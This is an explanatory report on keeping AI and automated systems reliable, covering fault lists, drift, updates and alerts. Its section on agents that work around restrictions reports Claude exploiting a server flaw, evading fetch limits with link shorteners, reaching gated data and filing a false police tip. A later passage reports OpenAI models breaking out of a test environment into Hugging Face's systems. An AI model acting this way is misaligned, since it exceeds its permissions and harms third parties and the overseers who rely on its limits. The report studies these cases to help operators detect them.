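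Invented content can also come with invented citations, so operators can't detect it just by looking for missing ones. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that don't exist and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. Operators therefore need to be told to open each source, which takes longer than checking that a source is cited.

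Tool failures, which come from timeouts or changes to the software the agent uses, are often more visible. For example, an agent that normally books a flight in eight steps might suddenly take thirty. Stale memory tends to build up where a system stores everything and has no way to resolve conflicts between old and new entries. Because some faults, like this one, grow the longer a system runs and others appear with an update, every list of faults needs a date and a software version.

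The general list leaves out severity, because severity depends on the job. An invented reference that would be an annoyance in a first draft could be a disaster in a drug dosing guide. Each organisation has to add its own severity ratings, with help from the people who do the work.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Unauthorised action became a practical problem for AI companies in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, found ways to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.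 Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An engineer could list this fault as "The agent may try to get around a restriction that blocks its task."

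The column for what the operator sees is harder to fill in, because an agent that gets around a block finishes the task and appears to have succeeded. If the agent stops when it is blocked, the engineer will notice the unfinished task. To catch a workaround, the engineer has to check the agent's actions as well as the result, for example by searching the log for a link shortener in a task that didn't need one.

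The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of a perpetrator.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The case therefore looks more like a gap in the restrictions than a way around one. Pan and colleagues include ambiguous operating procedures among the causes of unsafe actions. They recommend listing the tools and targets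 an agent may use, as well as what it must not do, and enforcing these limits with a separate check that the agent can't switch off. A check that allowed Claude only to read pages and follow links would have blocked the form, even though nobody had thought of police tips.

Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips.

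Anthropic did not know that anything had happened until 72 days after the tip, and the call to the police came nine days later, so faster reporting would have saved at most nine days. The list should state who would notice a fault like this and how soon. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

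### What makes a fault easy to remember

Even a complete list of faults is of little use if operators can't remember it while they work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested which patterns of error people can learn. They use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

Their participants played an online game about an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the player either accepted the judgement or pressed a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and the button paid nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting pays on average

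4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents,

which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. Players had no way to learn the task itself, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and varied the pattern of errors. In a simple version, Marvin was wrong about objects with one combination of two features, such as small circles. In a more complicated one, it was wrong about either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Players scored higher with the simple pattern. They also generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because each error had more possible explanations.

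Players improved with practice, but they often learned only part of the pattern of errors at first. One player, whose Marvin was wrong about all small circles, learned to override it on small red circles but still trusted it on small blue ones. It took the player about half the game, and several expensive mistakes, to work out that colour didn't matter.

Players also learned Marvin's faults more easily when the faults were consistent. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern, and never about others, more and more players learned to make the right choice, though more slowly than with a perfectly consistent pattern. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to half.

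The payments may explain part of that last result. With errors on both sides of the boundary, accepting Marvin's judgement on a "safe" object earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Players therefore had less to gain from learning the pattern, and less clear evidence of it. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so the results describe people who did fairly well. The game deliberately left out expertise, and a bridge inspector who knows why water hides cracks might learn that pattern much faster.

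Still, the experiment gives some guidance on how to describe a fault. The condition should be short and use features the operator can see. "Wet concrete" is better than "low contrast in the blue channel", even if the second describes the drone's errors more precisely.

When mistakes have serious consequences, the condition listed for a fault should be slightly too broad rather than too narrow. A player who distrusted Marvin on all small objects lost 4 cents on each unnecessary check, while one who distrusted it only on small red circles lost 16 cents on each small blue circle that Marvin got wrong. Broad conditions take up the operator's time, so this works only if there are few of them.

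Operators don't have to discover the pattern through their own mistakes, as the players did. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers describe how a system performed on particular groups of cases in testing, and show these descriptions to users. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could cope with a somewhat more complicated error boundary if they could see a running record of the errors. Research on this is still limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI error.

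### Explaining a fault can raise trust too far

Listing an automated system's likely faults can make operators less cautious, as Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). In three studies, university students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first they thought the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

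The explanation helped when the aid was good, because it stopped people from giving up on the aid after a few errors, but it did harm when the aid was poor. Perhaps people who know why an aid makes errors excuse each one as an exception, however many there are. The students were not experts, and spotting soldiers in slides was not their job, but the effect does not seem specific to students.

A fault list should say how often each fault occurs and what the operator should do about it, as well as what causes it. "Water can hide fine cracks" explains an inspection drone's mistakes without saying how common they are, and an inspector may find it reassuring. A better entry is "In rain, the drone misjudges 7 images in 100, compared with 2 in dry weather. Water can hide fine cracks, so examine every wet image yourself." The inspector can use the rate to judge how much to trust the drone. If the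 rate is too high for the job, the organisation should stop using the drone in rain, even if the cause is understood.

### Faults that nobody has listed

A list covers only the faults that someone has thought of. Anthropic's instructions to Claude amounted to a list of foreseen dangers, which did not include police tips. Faults can also combine, and few teams have time to consider all 190 pairs that 20 faults can form. A sensible last row covers anything unexpected and gives the operator one safe action that works without a diagnosis, such as landing the drone or cutting off the agent's access.

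Incident reports are the main way to extend the list. Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Someone reports the failure, an engineer finds the cause, and the team makes a change and compares the failure rate before and after. To keep the fault list current, the engineer also adds a row or corrects an existing one. Near misses should count too, since a drone that almost hits a pier reveals the same fault as one that hits it.

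One organisation's incident can also lead another to find faults in its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Fortune (2026) reported that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and that the review found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from a test.

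Even that review missed an incident, because its search overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

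In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Any organisation that tests agents can add this fault to its own list: "The test environment may be connected to the internet. Check the connection before each run, even if the instructions describe it as offline."

Public registers make such cases easier to find. The OECD's register includes the Claude incidents under the title *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry's summary is AI-generated, so an analyst should check the original account before copying a cause into a fault list.

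An organisation's incident reports can also give a rough idea of how much its list is missing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a rule for this kind of problem. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If a highways department has 60 reports, and nine kinds of fault appear only once among them, the chance is about 9/60, or 15%. The rule assumes that the drone and its work stay the same, and it leaves out faults that nobody notices.

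## How reliability changes over time

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot air-defence missiles was protecting the air base there, but it did not fire because its radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and its tracking had become less accurate with every hour. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, traced the loss of accuracy to a rounding error in the computer's timekeeping.

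After the radar detects a fast object, the computer predicts where a Scud would be a moment later and examines only that area, known as the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so after 100 hours it stood at 3,600,000. To get seconds, the computer multiplied this by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer's registers had room for only 24 bits. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, cutting off the remaining digits made the stored number 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was

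360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.34 seconds,

and a Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

This error was harmless until programmers adapted the Patriot to fast missiles. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are too low by a third of a second, the error cancels in the subtraction. Skeel found that the programmers had added a more accurate time conversion during the adaptation, but had missed some of the about half a dozen places in the program that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error in the result.

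The table below gives GAO's figures, with an added last column that scales up the 20% shift found in Israeli data after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
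| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

A Patriot battery could not track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50%, so the battery at Dhahran had probably been useless against Scuds for more than three days when one struck there.

The designers expected crews to run the Patriot for only a few hours in one place, and to use it against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia, crews kept it running in one place for longer than the designers had planned, and used it against missiles flying at five times the speed of sound.

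Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots, but US commanders did not, because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. The Army's Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February, which gave the Army two weeks' warning. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the limit was easy to calculate: 8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to calculate this limit. They assumed that other crews never ran their systems for eight hours or more at a time, and they included a correction in new software, which they released on 16 February.

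On 21 February, the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long that was. Crews could have removed the error by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have been shorter and far more useful than the warning. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

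Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* differ on some of this. According to them, operators received no alert, and the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but was not in the battery's computer until after the attack. Army investigators also said that nobody would ever know the exact reason for the failure. A restart would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds.

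### Six causes of change

A reliability figure can go out of date for several reasons, including how long the system has been running. In the strict sense, drift comes from a change in the inputs or the world while the system stays the same. An update is a deliberate change to the system. The other causes in the table are neither drift nor updates, but an operator may find it hard to tell any of these causes apart.

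| Cause | Example | Usual speed | What it looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation within a run | The Patriot's clock, or memory that fills up | Minutes to days | Results worsen with running time and recover after a restart |
| Wear | A weak motor or a scratched lens | Weeks to years | One unit gets worse than the others, and a restart doesn't help |
| A shift in inputs | More rain, or a different mix of patients | Days to years | Unusual cases become common, while familiar ones go as well as before |
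| A shift in the right answer | A stricter definition of a dangerous crack | Overnight for a new rule, years for a new treatment | Inputs look normal, but experts disagree with the system more often |
| An update | A new model or a new configuration | Immediate | Results jump on a particular date, perhaps with no change of name |
| A change in use | Operators check less, or assign longer tasks | Weeks to months | The system scores as well as ever in tests, but the team makes more errors |

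The two shifts affect a table of reliability figures differently. In a wet season, the bridge drone's average reliability falls, but the separate figures for rain and dry weather still hold, so inspectors can keep working as before.

Suppose instead that the highways department lowers the width at which it considers a crack dangerous from 0.3 mm to 0.2 mm. The drone will go on passing 0.25 mm cracks as safe. Those judgements are now errors, although the bridges, the images and the drone have not changed. The old error rates are now wrong in every kind of weather, and somebody has to measure them again.

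Operators can narrow down the cause by keeping a set of cases with known answers and rerunning them from time to time. If the drone's software now misjudges old images that it used to get right, the software has changed. If it does as well as ever on the old images but worse on new ones, the cause is elsewhere. Stored images bypass the camera, so this test can't reveal a scratched lens. An inspector can check the lens by photographing the same test wall every month.

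Slow changes are easy to miss. If the drone's reliability fell steadily from 98% to 95% over a year, it would drop by a quarter of a percentage point each month. With 100 images a month, the monthly result typically varies by about 1.4 points by chance, so comparing neighbouring months would not reveal the decline. Statistical methods can detect such a trend, but only with a long enough record.

### How hospital models drift

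Some of the best evidence on drift comes from hospitals, because they keep records of what happened to each patient. Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). They built the models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, then tested them unchanged on admissions from each of the next nine years.

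All seven models kept their discrimination, meaning they still ranked patients about as well as before, but their calibration declined because they increasingly overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the machine-learning models, including a random forest and a neural network.

A falling rate of injury explains much of this. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the rate fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. A model that still predicted 7.7% on average would overstate the risk by about a quarter, even if it ranked every patient correctly. The same paper reports that the AUROC, the measure of discrimination described earlier, stayed at roughly 0.75 throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

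EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted much further. In data from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the model at first predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Patients' recorded risk factors had worsened while a smaller share of patients died, so the same risk factors now meant a lower risk of death. A surgeon who took the figures literally in 2011 might have refused to operate on someone who would probably have survived.

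A hospital can use recent results to correct stated risks like these. Davis and colleagues recommend doing so whenever drift is rapid, not only on a fixed schedule every year or two.

#### A sudden change in patients

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study covered 24 hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, and aligned each hospital's data by the date of its first COVID-19 case.

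Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the model produced 953 alerts a day for 10,159 patients, or 9%. Three weeks after it, the model produced 1,363 alerts a day for 6,634 patients, or 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the healthiest patients were missing, which explains part of the rise in the percentage of patients with alerts. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come to only 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect patients who were sicker or had a different illness.

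A system can become less useful to its operators without making more errors. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study doesn't show that the model had become less reliable. Many of the extra alerts may have been for people in real danger. But the nurses still had 43% more alerts to deal with during a pandemic, and their procedures assumed bacterial sepsis.

The weekly figures also show why the number of alerts should be compared with the number of patients. In the week after the first case, alerts fell slightly, from 921 to 911 a day, because the hospitals were emptying, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 11%. Someone watching only the count would have noticed nothing until a week later.

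#### Four systems in daily use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems that doctors were using at a large healthcare organisation. The study covers 18 to 24 months and between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions for each system. Nobody retrained the systems or altered their alert limits during that time, so any change had to come from outside them.

The table gives their discrimination and calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme. Ignoring any general tendency to overestimate or underestimate, at a slope of 0.71 a stated risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 83%, and a stated risk of 10% to about 17%.

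| System | AUROC in validation | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope in validation | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

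Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declined before discrimination. AUROC and calibration slope are on different scales, so comparing the sizes of their drops proves little, but the margins of error support the conclusion for the first two systems. For patient deterioration, the fall in AUROC during the first six months was within the range expected by chance, while the fall in slope was well outside it. The scan-based system fits the pattern less well, because its discrimination declined early and had fallen the most by the end.

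The decline was more closely associated with changes in how staff recorded data than with changes in the patients. In the deterioration system, its association with missing inputs was about eight times as strong as its association with patient demographics. The missing inputs included recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not come back when the system made its prediction. It is not unusual for a nurse to enter a temperature an hour late, and the system then makes its prediction without it.

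This is useful because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, while it may have to wait two weeks to find out whether a patient had sepsis and up to eight weeks to confirm a diagnosis. But the evidence is only a correlation, and many things besides missing data may have changed over the same months. It also comes from one organisation and a single author, with about two dozen monthly figures per system.

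Once doctors act on a system's warnings, patient outcomes can become a misleading measure of its accuracy. If a sepsis warning leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the record contains a high predicted risk and no sepsis, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the statistics. Davis and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their models on past records, where the predictions could not have affected anybody's care.

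### AI services that change under the same name

A hospital usually knows which version of a model it has installed, but customers of an online AI service may not know which version they are using. The supplier can change the model overnight without changing its name.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same months, so an operator who had chosen GPT-4 for this task in March would have had the worse model by June.

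The test had 500 primes and 500 composites, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite, so it got almost every composite right and almost every prime wrong. Its average accuracy had fallen by 33 percentage points, but the more important change for the operator was that its errors were now concentrated in one easily described group.

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to a change in how the model responded when told to reason step by step. In March it did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters, but in June it mostly answered just yes or no, averaging four characters. These models are now only of historical interest, but an update can still stop the same instructions from working for anyone who builds a product on somebody else's model.

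In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its automated tests had looked good and that users who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead. User approval is a poor check for flattery, since people may like being told they are right.

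#### Claude in 2025 and 2026

A system can become less reliable without any change to its model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how faults in the servers and software that run its Claude models made some answers worse in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, the company's systems began to send 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August raised this share sharply, to 16% in the worst hour. In late August, a configuration error inserted stray characters into some answers, such as Thai words in reply to an English question. Around the same time, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each word and removed an old workaround they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that could exclude the most probable word from the options.

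The first fault was hard to see in average reliability. If, for example, a correctly routed request succeeds 90% of the time and a misrouted one 70%, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall rate from 90% to 89.84%, a drop no ordinary test would detect. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so a user whose first request was misrouted could have 70% reliability for a whole session while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

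Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared, Anthropic announced on its status site that it had found the root causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product around the model:

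- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. It reversed this on 7 April, after users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
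- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The second change combines two of the causes in the earlier table. It arrived as an update, but its effect built up within a session, like the error in the Patriot's clock. Users who knew about the fault could have avoided it by starting a new session.

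Anthropic had tested all three changes, but many of its staff were using different builds from the public, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the people looking for it. Customers with good records were in some ways better placed to notice problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her own session files, containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account describes largely the same symptoms, but doesn't confirm everything in her analysis.

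Many AI services let customers stay on a fixed, dated version of a model, which would have protected them from the change that Chen and colleagues measured. Staying on one version would not have helped with the misrouted requests in 2025, because the model was the same and the fault was in the servers. To know whether a service still works, an operator has to test the whole service, as delivered, on the actual job.

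### Why a better version can make a team worse

Even an update that makes a system more accurate can harm its users if it changes where the errors occur.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with the assembly-line game described earlier. They report the test in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short version of their paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Players judged 150 objects with help from Marvin, the imaginary AI system. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

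For some players, Marvin's new errors were a subset of the old ones. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players scored better after the update. Others got a Marvin that was just as accurate but made errors on objects it used to judge correctly. They did worse than players who had no update, because they had to learn the pattern again and lost 16 cents for each mistake.

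Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version of a system is right on 90 of 100 cases and the new version is right on 94, but four of the new version's six errors are on cases the old version got right.

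| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The compatibility is 86/90, or 95.6%, but the update can still make the team less accurate. Suppose an operator has learned exactly which ten cases the old version gets wrong, corrects those ten and trusts the rest, so the team makes no errors. If the operator keeps checking the same ten cases after the update, four of the new version's six errors get through, and eight of the checks are unnecessary. The system's error rate falls from 10% to 6%, but the team's rises from zero to 4%.

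In the formula from the beginning of this report, *e* × (1 − *r*), the update lowered *e* from 10% to 6% but also lowered *r*, the share of errors that fall in cases the operator checks, from 1 to 1/3.

When both versions are accurate, the score stays high even if every error is new. With these totals, it could not fall below 84/90, or 93.3%. The share of errors that are new (here four out of six) is a clearer warning, so it makes sense to report both.

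With real data, compatibility can be very low. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. In one comparison on hospital deaths, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40. Most updates are smaller than this, so the result is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Developers can reduce the problem by adding an extra penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. At first this makes the new version much more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but making it very compatible may mean losing some of the improvement.

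That sacrifice isn't always worth making, because relearning is temporary and better accuracy lasts. If a crew makes 20 extra errors while getting used to a new version, and then makes one fewer error a week than before the update, the new version will have prevented as many errors as it caused after 20 weeks. If the supplier releases a new version every month and each one changes where the errors occur, the crew never reaches that point. Frequent updates therefore need more compatibility than rare ones.

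AI agents complicate the measurement because they can give different results on the same task. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on every task, independently each time, its compatibility with a second run of itself would be only 90%, although nothing has changed. A tester should first compare two sets of runs of the old version, and count an update as disruptive only if its results differ from the old version's more than those two sets differ from each other.

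### Before and after an update

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change. They recommend documenting every such change, including a new prompt or workflow, and retesting the parts it affects. It is often hard to tell which parts those are. For example, Anthropic's instruction to write shorter messages looks like a matter of style, but it made the code worse.

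A retest should run both versions on the same cases, grouped by the circumstances that matter to operators. The comparison above, in which eight of 100 cases got better and four got worse, would be too small. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time. Even 300 independent cases without a new error would still be compatible with new errors on up to 1% of cases.

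Another good test is to run both versions on live work with only one visible. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model this way in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Four US health systems had switched to the new version, while the first kept calculating scores in the background. Over 227,091 hospital visits, the new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

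Each site still had to relearn what a score from the new model meant. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital would have to set its alert limit at a score of 14, and another health system at 37. A score of 25 would trigger an alert at the first but not at the second. A doctor who moved between them, or a hospital that copied its limit from elsewhere, could make serious mistakes even with a model that was better in every respect. For the same reason, a hospital should reset its limits whenever it installs a new version. Each site had also tuned the new model on its own past patients, so the results from one are only a rough guide to the others.

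A side-by-side trial before the switch would be safer still, since operators could see which cases the new version handles differently before relying on it. When making the switch, the supplier can release the update to a small group first and wait for faults to appear. This works for faults that show up quickly and often, but less well for one like Claude's forgetfulness, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

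The supplier should then tell operators the results. Vague phrases such as "improved accuracy" or "very long run times" don't help them. For the bridge drone, a notice might read: "From Monday, the drone will find more fine cracks in wet concrete. It will miss more cracks in deep shadow, about 6 in 100, up from 2. Check shaded images yourself." The supplier should publish the cases that got worse even when the overall result is excellent, because those are where an experienced operator's habits have become dangerous. Operators' trust also takes time to adjust after reliability changes, so one notice may not be enough.

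Keeping the old version available lets operators go back to it if the new one has problems, as ChatGPT users did when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. It also lets a crew finish a critical job before switching. Old versions can't be kept forever, because they cost money to run, may contain security holes, and also drift in reliability.

Caution about updates also has drawbacks. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation put a battery out of action for at least one or two hours. Yet the most important correction came a day late. When a fix is delayed, operators need an interim rule, such as restarting the system every eight hours.

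#### The FDA's rules on planned changes

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that use AI. A maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Reapplying would be slow for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device. It describes the changes the maker intends to make, how the maker will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The device must keep its intended use, and changes outside the plan go through the ordinary process.

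For example, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it each year on recent patients, and commit to releasing the retrained version only if it catches at least as many cases as before at every test hospital. The maker would need a new application to have the model predict a different disease.

The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on these plans recommends that makers set their test criteria in advance and explain how they will tell users about each change. This covers much of what an operator needs. But the guidance isn't binding, and a plan that sets a minimum only for average accuracy would allow the update from 90 to 94 correct cases, even though it introduces four new errors. A maker could rule out such updates by adding a limit on new errors to the plan.

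The plan also covers only the maker's changes to the device. If nurses start entering vital signs an hour later than they used to, the device is still as the FDA authorised it, and the hospital has to notice the difference itself.

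## Setting tripwire alerts

A tripwire alert notifies the operator when a monitored quantity crosses a limit set in advance. For example, hospital staff can't spend all day checking whether vital signs arrive late, but a computer can count the late readings and notify someone when there are too many.

The airfare alert in the MITRE guide has a quantity and a limit. Whoever sets up an alert about a serious problem should also write down how much time it leaves to act, who receives it, and what that person should do. The Army's warning to Patriot crews about "very long run times" gave a quantity without a limit. There was no effective alert for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip.

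The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for chemical plants and similar sites, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By that definition, a notice that requires no action belongs in a log.

The limit depends on how much time the operator needs. Suppose one of the bridge drone's motors is wearing out, so the power it needs to hover rises by two percentage points a week, and a new motor takes three weeks to arrive. The alert has to sound at 94% power at the latest, because three more weeks of wear will raise it to 100%. A limit of 85% would be safer, since gusts take extra power and the wear may speed up. McDermott and colleagues also require an alert to come early enough, and with enough information, for the operator to intervene effectively.

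### Watching inputs or watching errors

A reliability alert can monitor the system's inputs, its outputs, or its error rate. Pan and colleagues recommend checking both inputs and outputs. The table applies this to the bridge drone.

| Watched quantity | Example | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More images are dark or blurred | Almost none | Errors can rise while the inputs look normal |
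| The system's behaviour | The drone refers more images to an inspector | Almost none | Confident errors don't show up |
| People's behaviour | Inspectors overrule the drone more often | Hours or days | Complacent inspectors overrule it less |
| Errors | More wrong judgements in a checked sample | Until somebody knows the right answer | Checking takes time |

Watching inputs is fast but indirect. A wet week would trigger a needless rainfall alert, while a stricter definition of a dangerous crack would raise the error rate without triggering any alert.

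Monitoring errors directly means waiting for the true answer, which for a missed crack may not come until the next inspection by hand, perhaps years later. The highways department can shorten the wait by paying an inspector to judge, for example, 20 dry-weather images a day without seeing the drone's results. The images have to be a random sample, because an inspector who looks only at images the drone has flagged will never find a crack it missed.

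It makes sense to use both kinds of alert, checking more images when the inputs change and no longer relying on the drone when errors rise.

### The cumulative sum test

A weekly limit on errors can raise false alarms and miss errors that cluster across two weeks. If the drone normally gets 2% of dry images wrong and an inspector checks 100 a week, the limit might be five errors. Chance alone would produce five or more in about one week in twenty. Four errors on a Friday and four more on Monday would not trigger an alert, because each week is counted separately.

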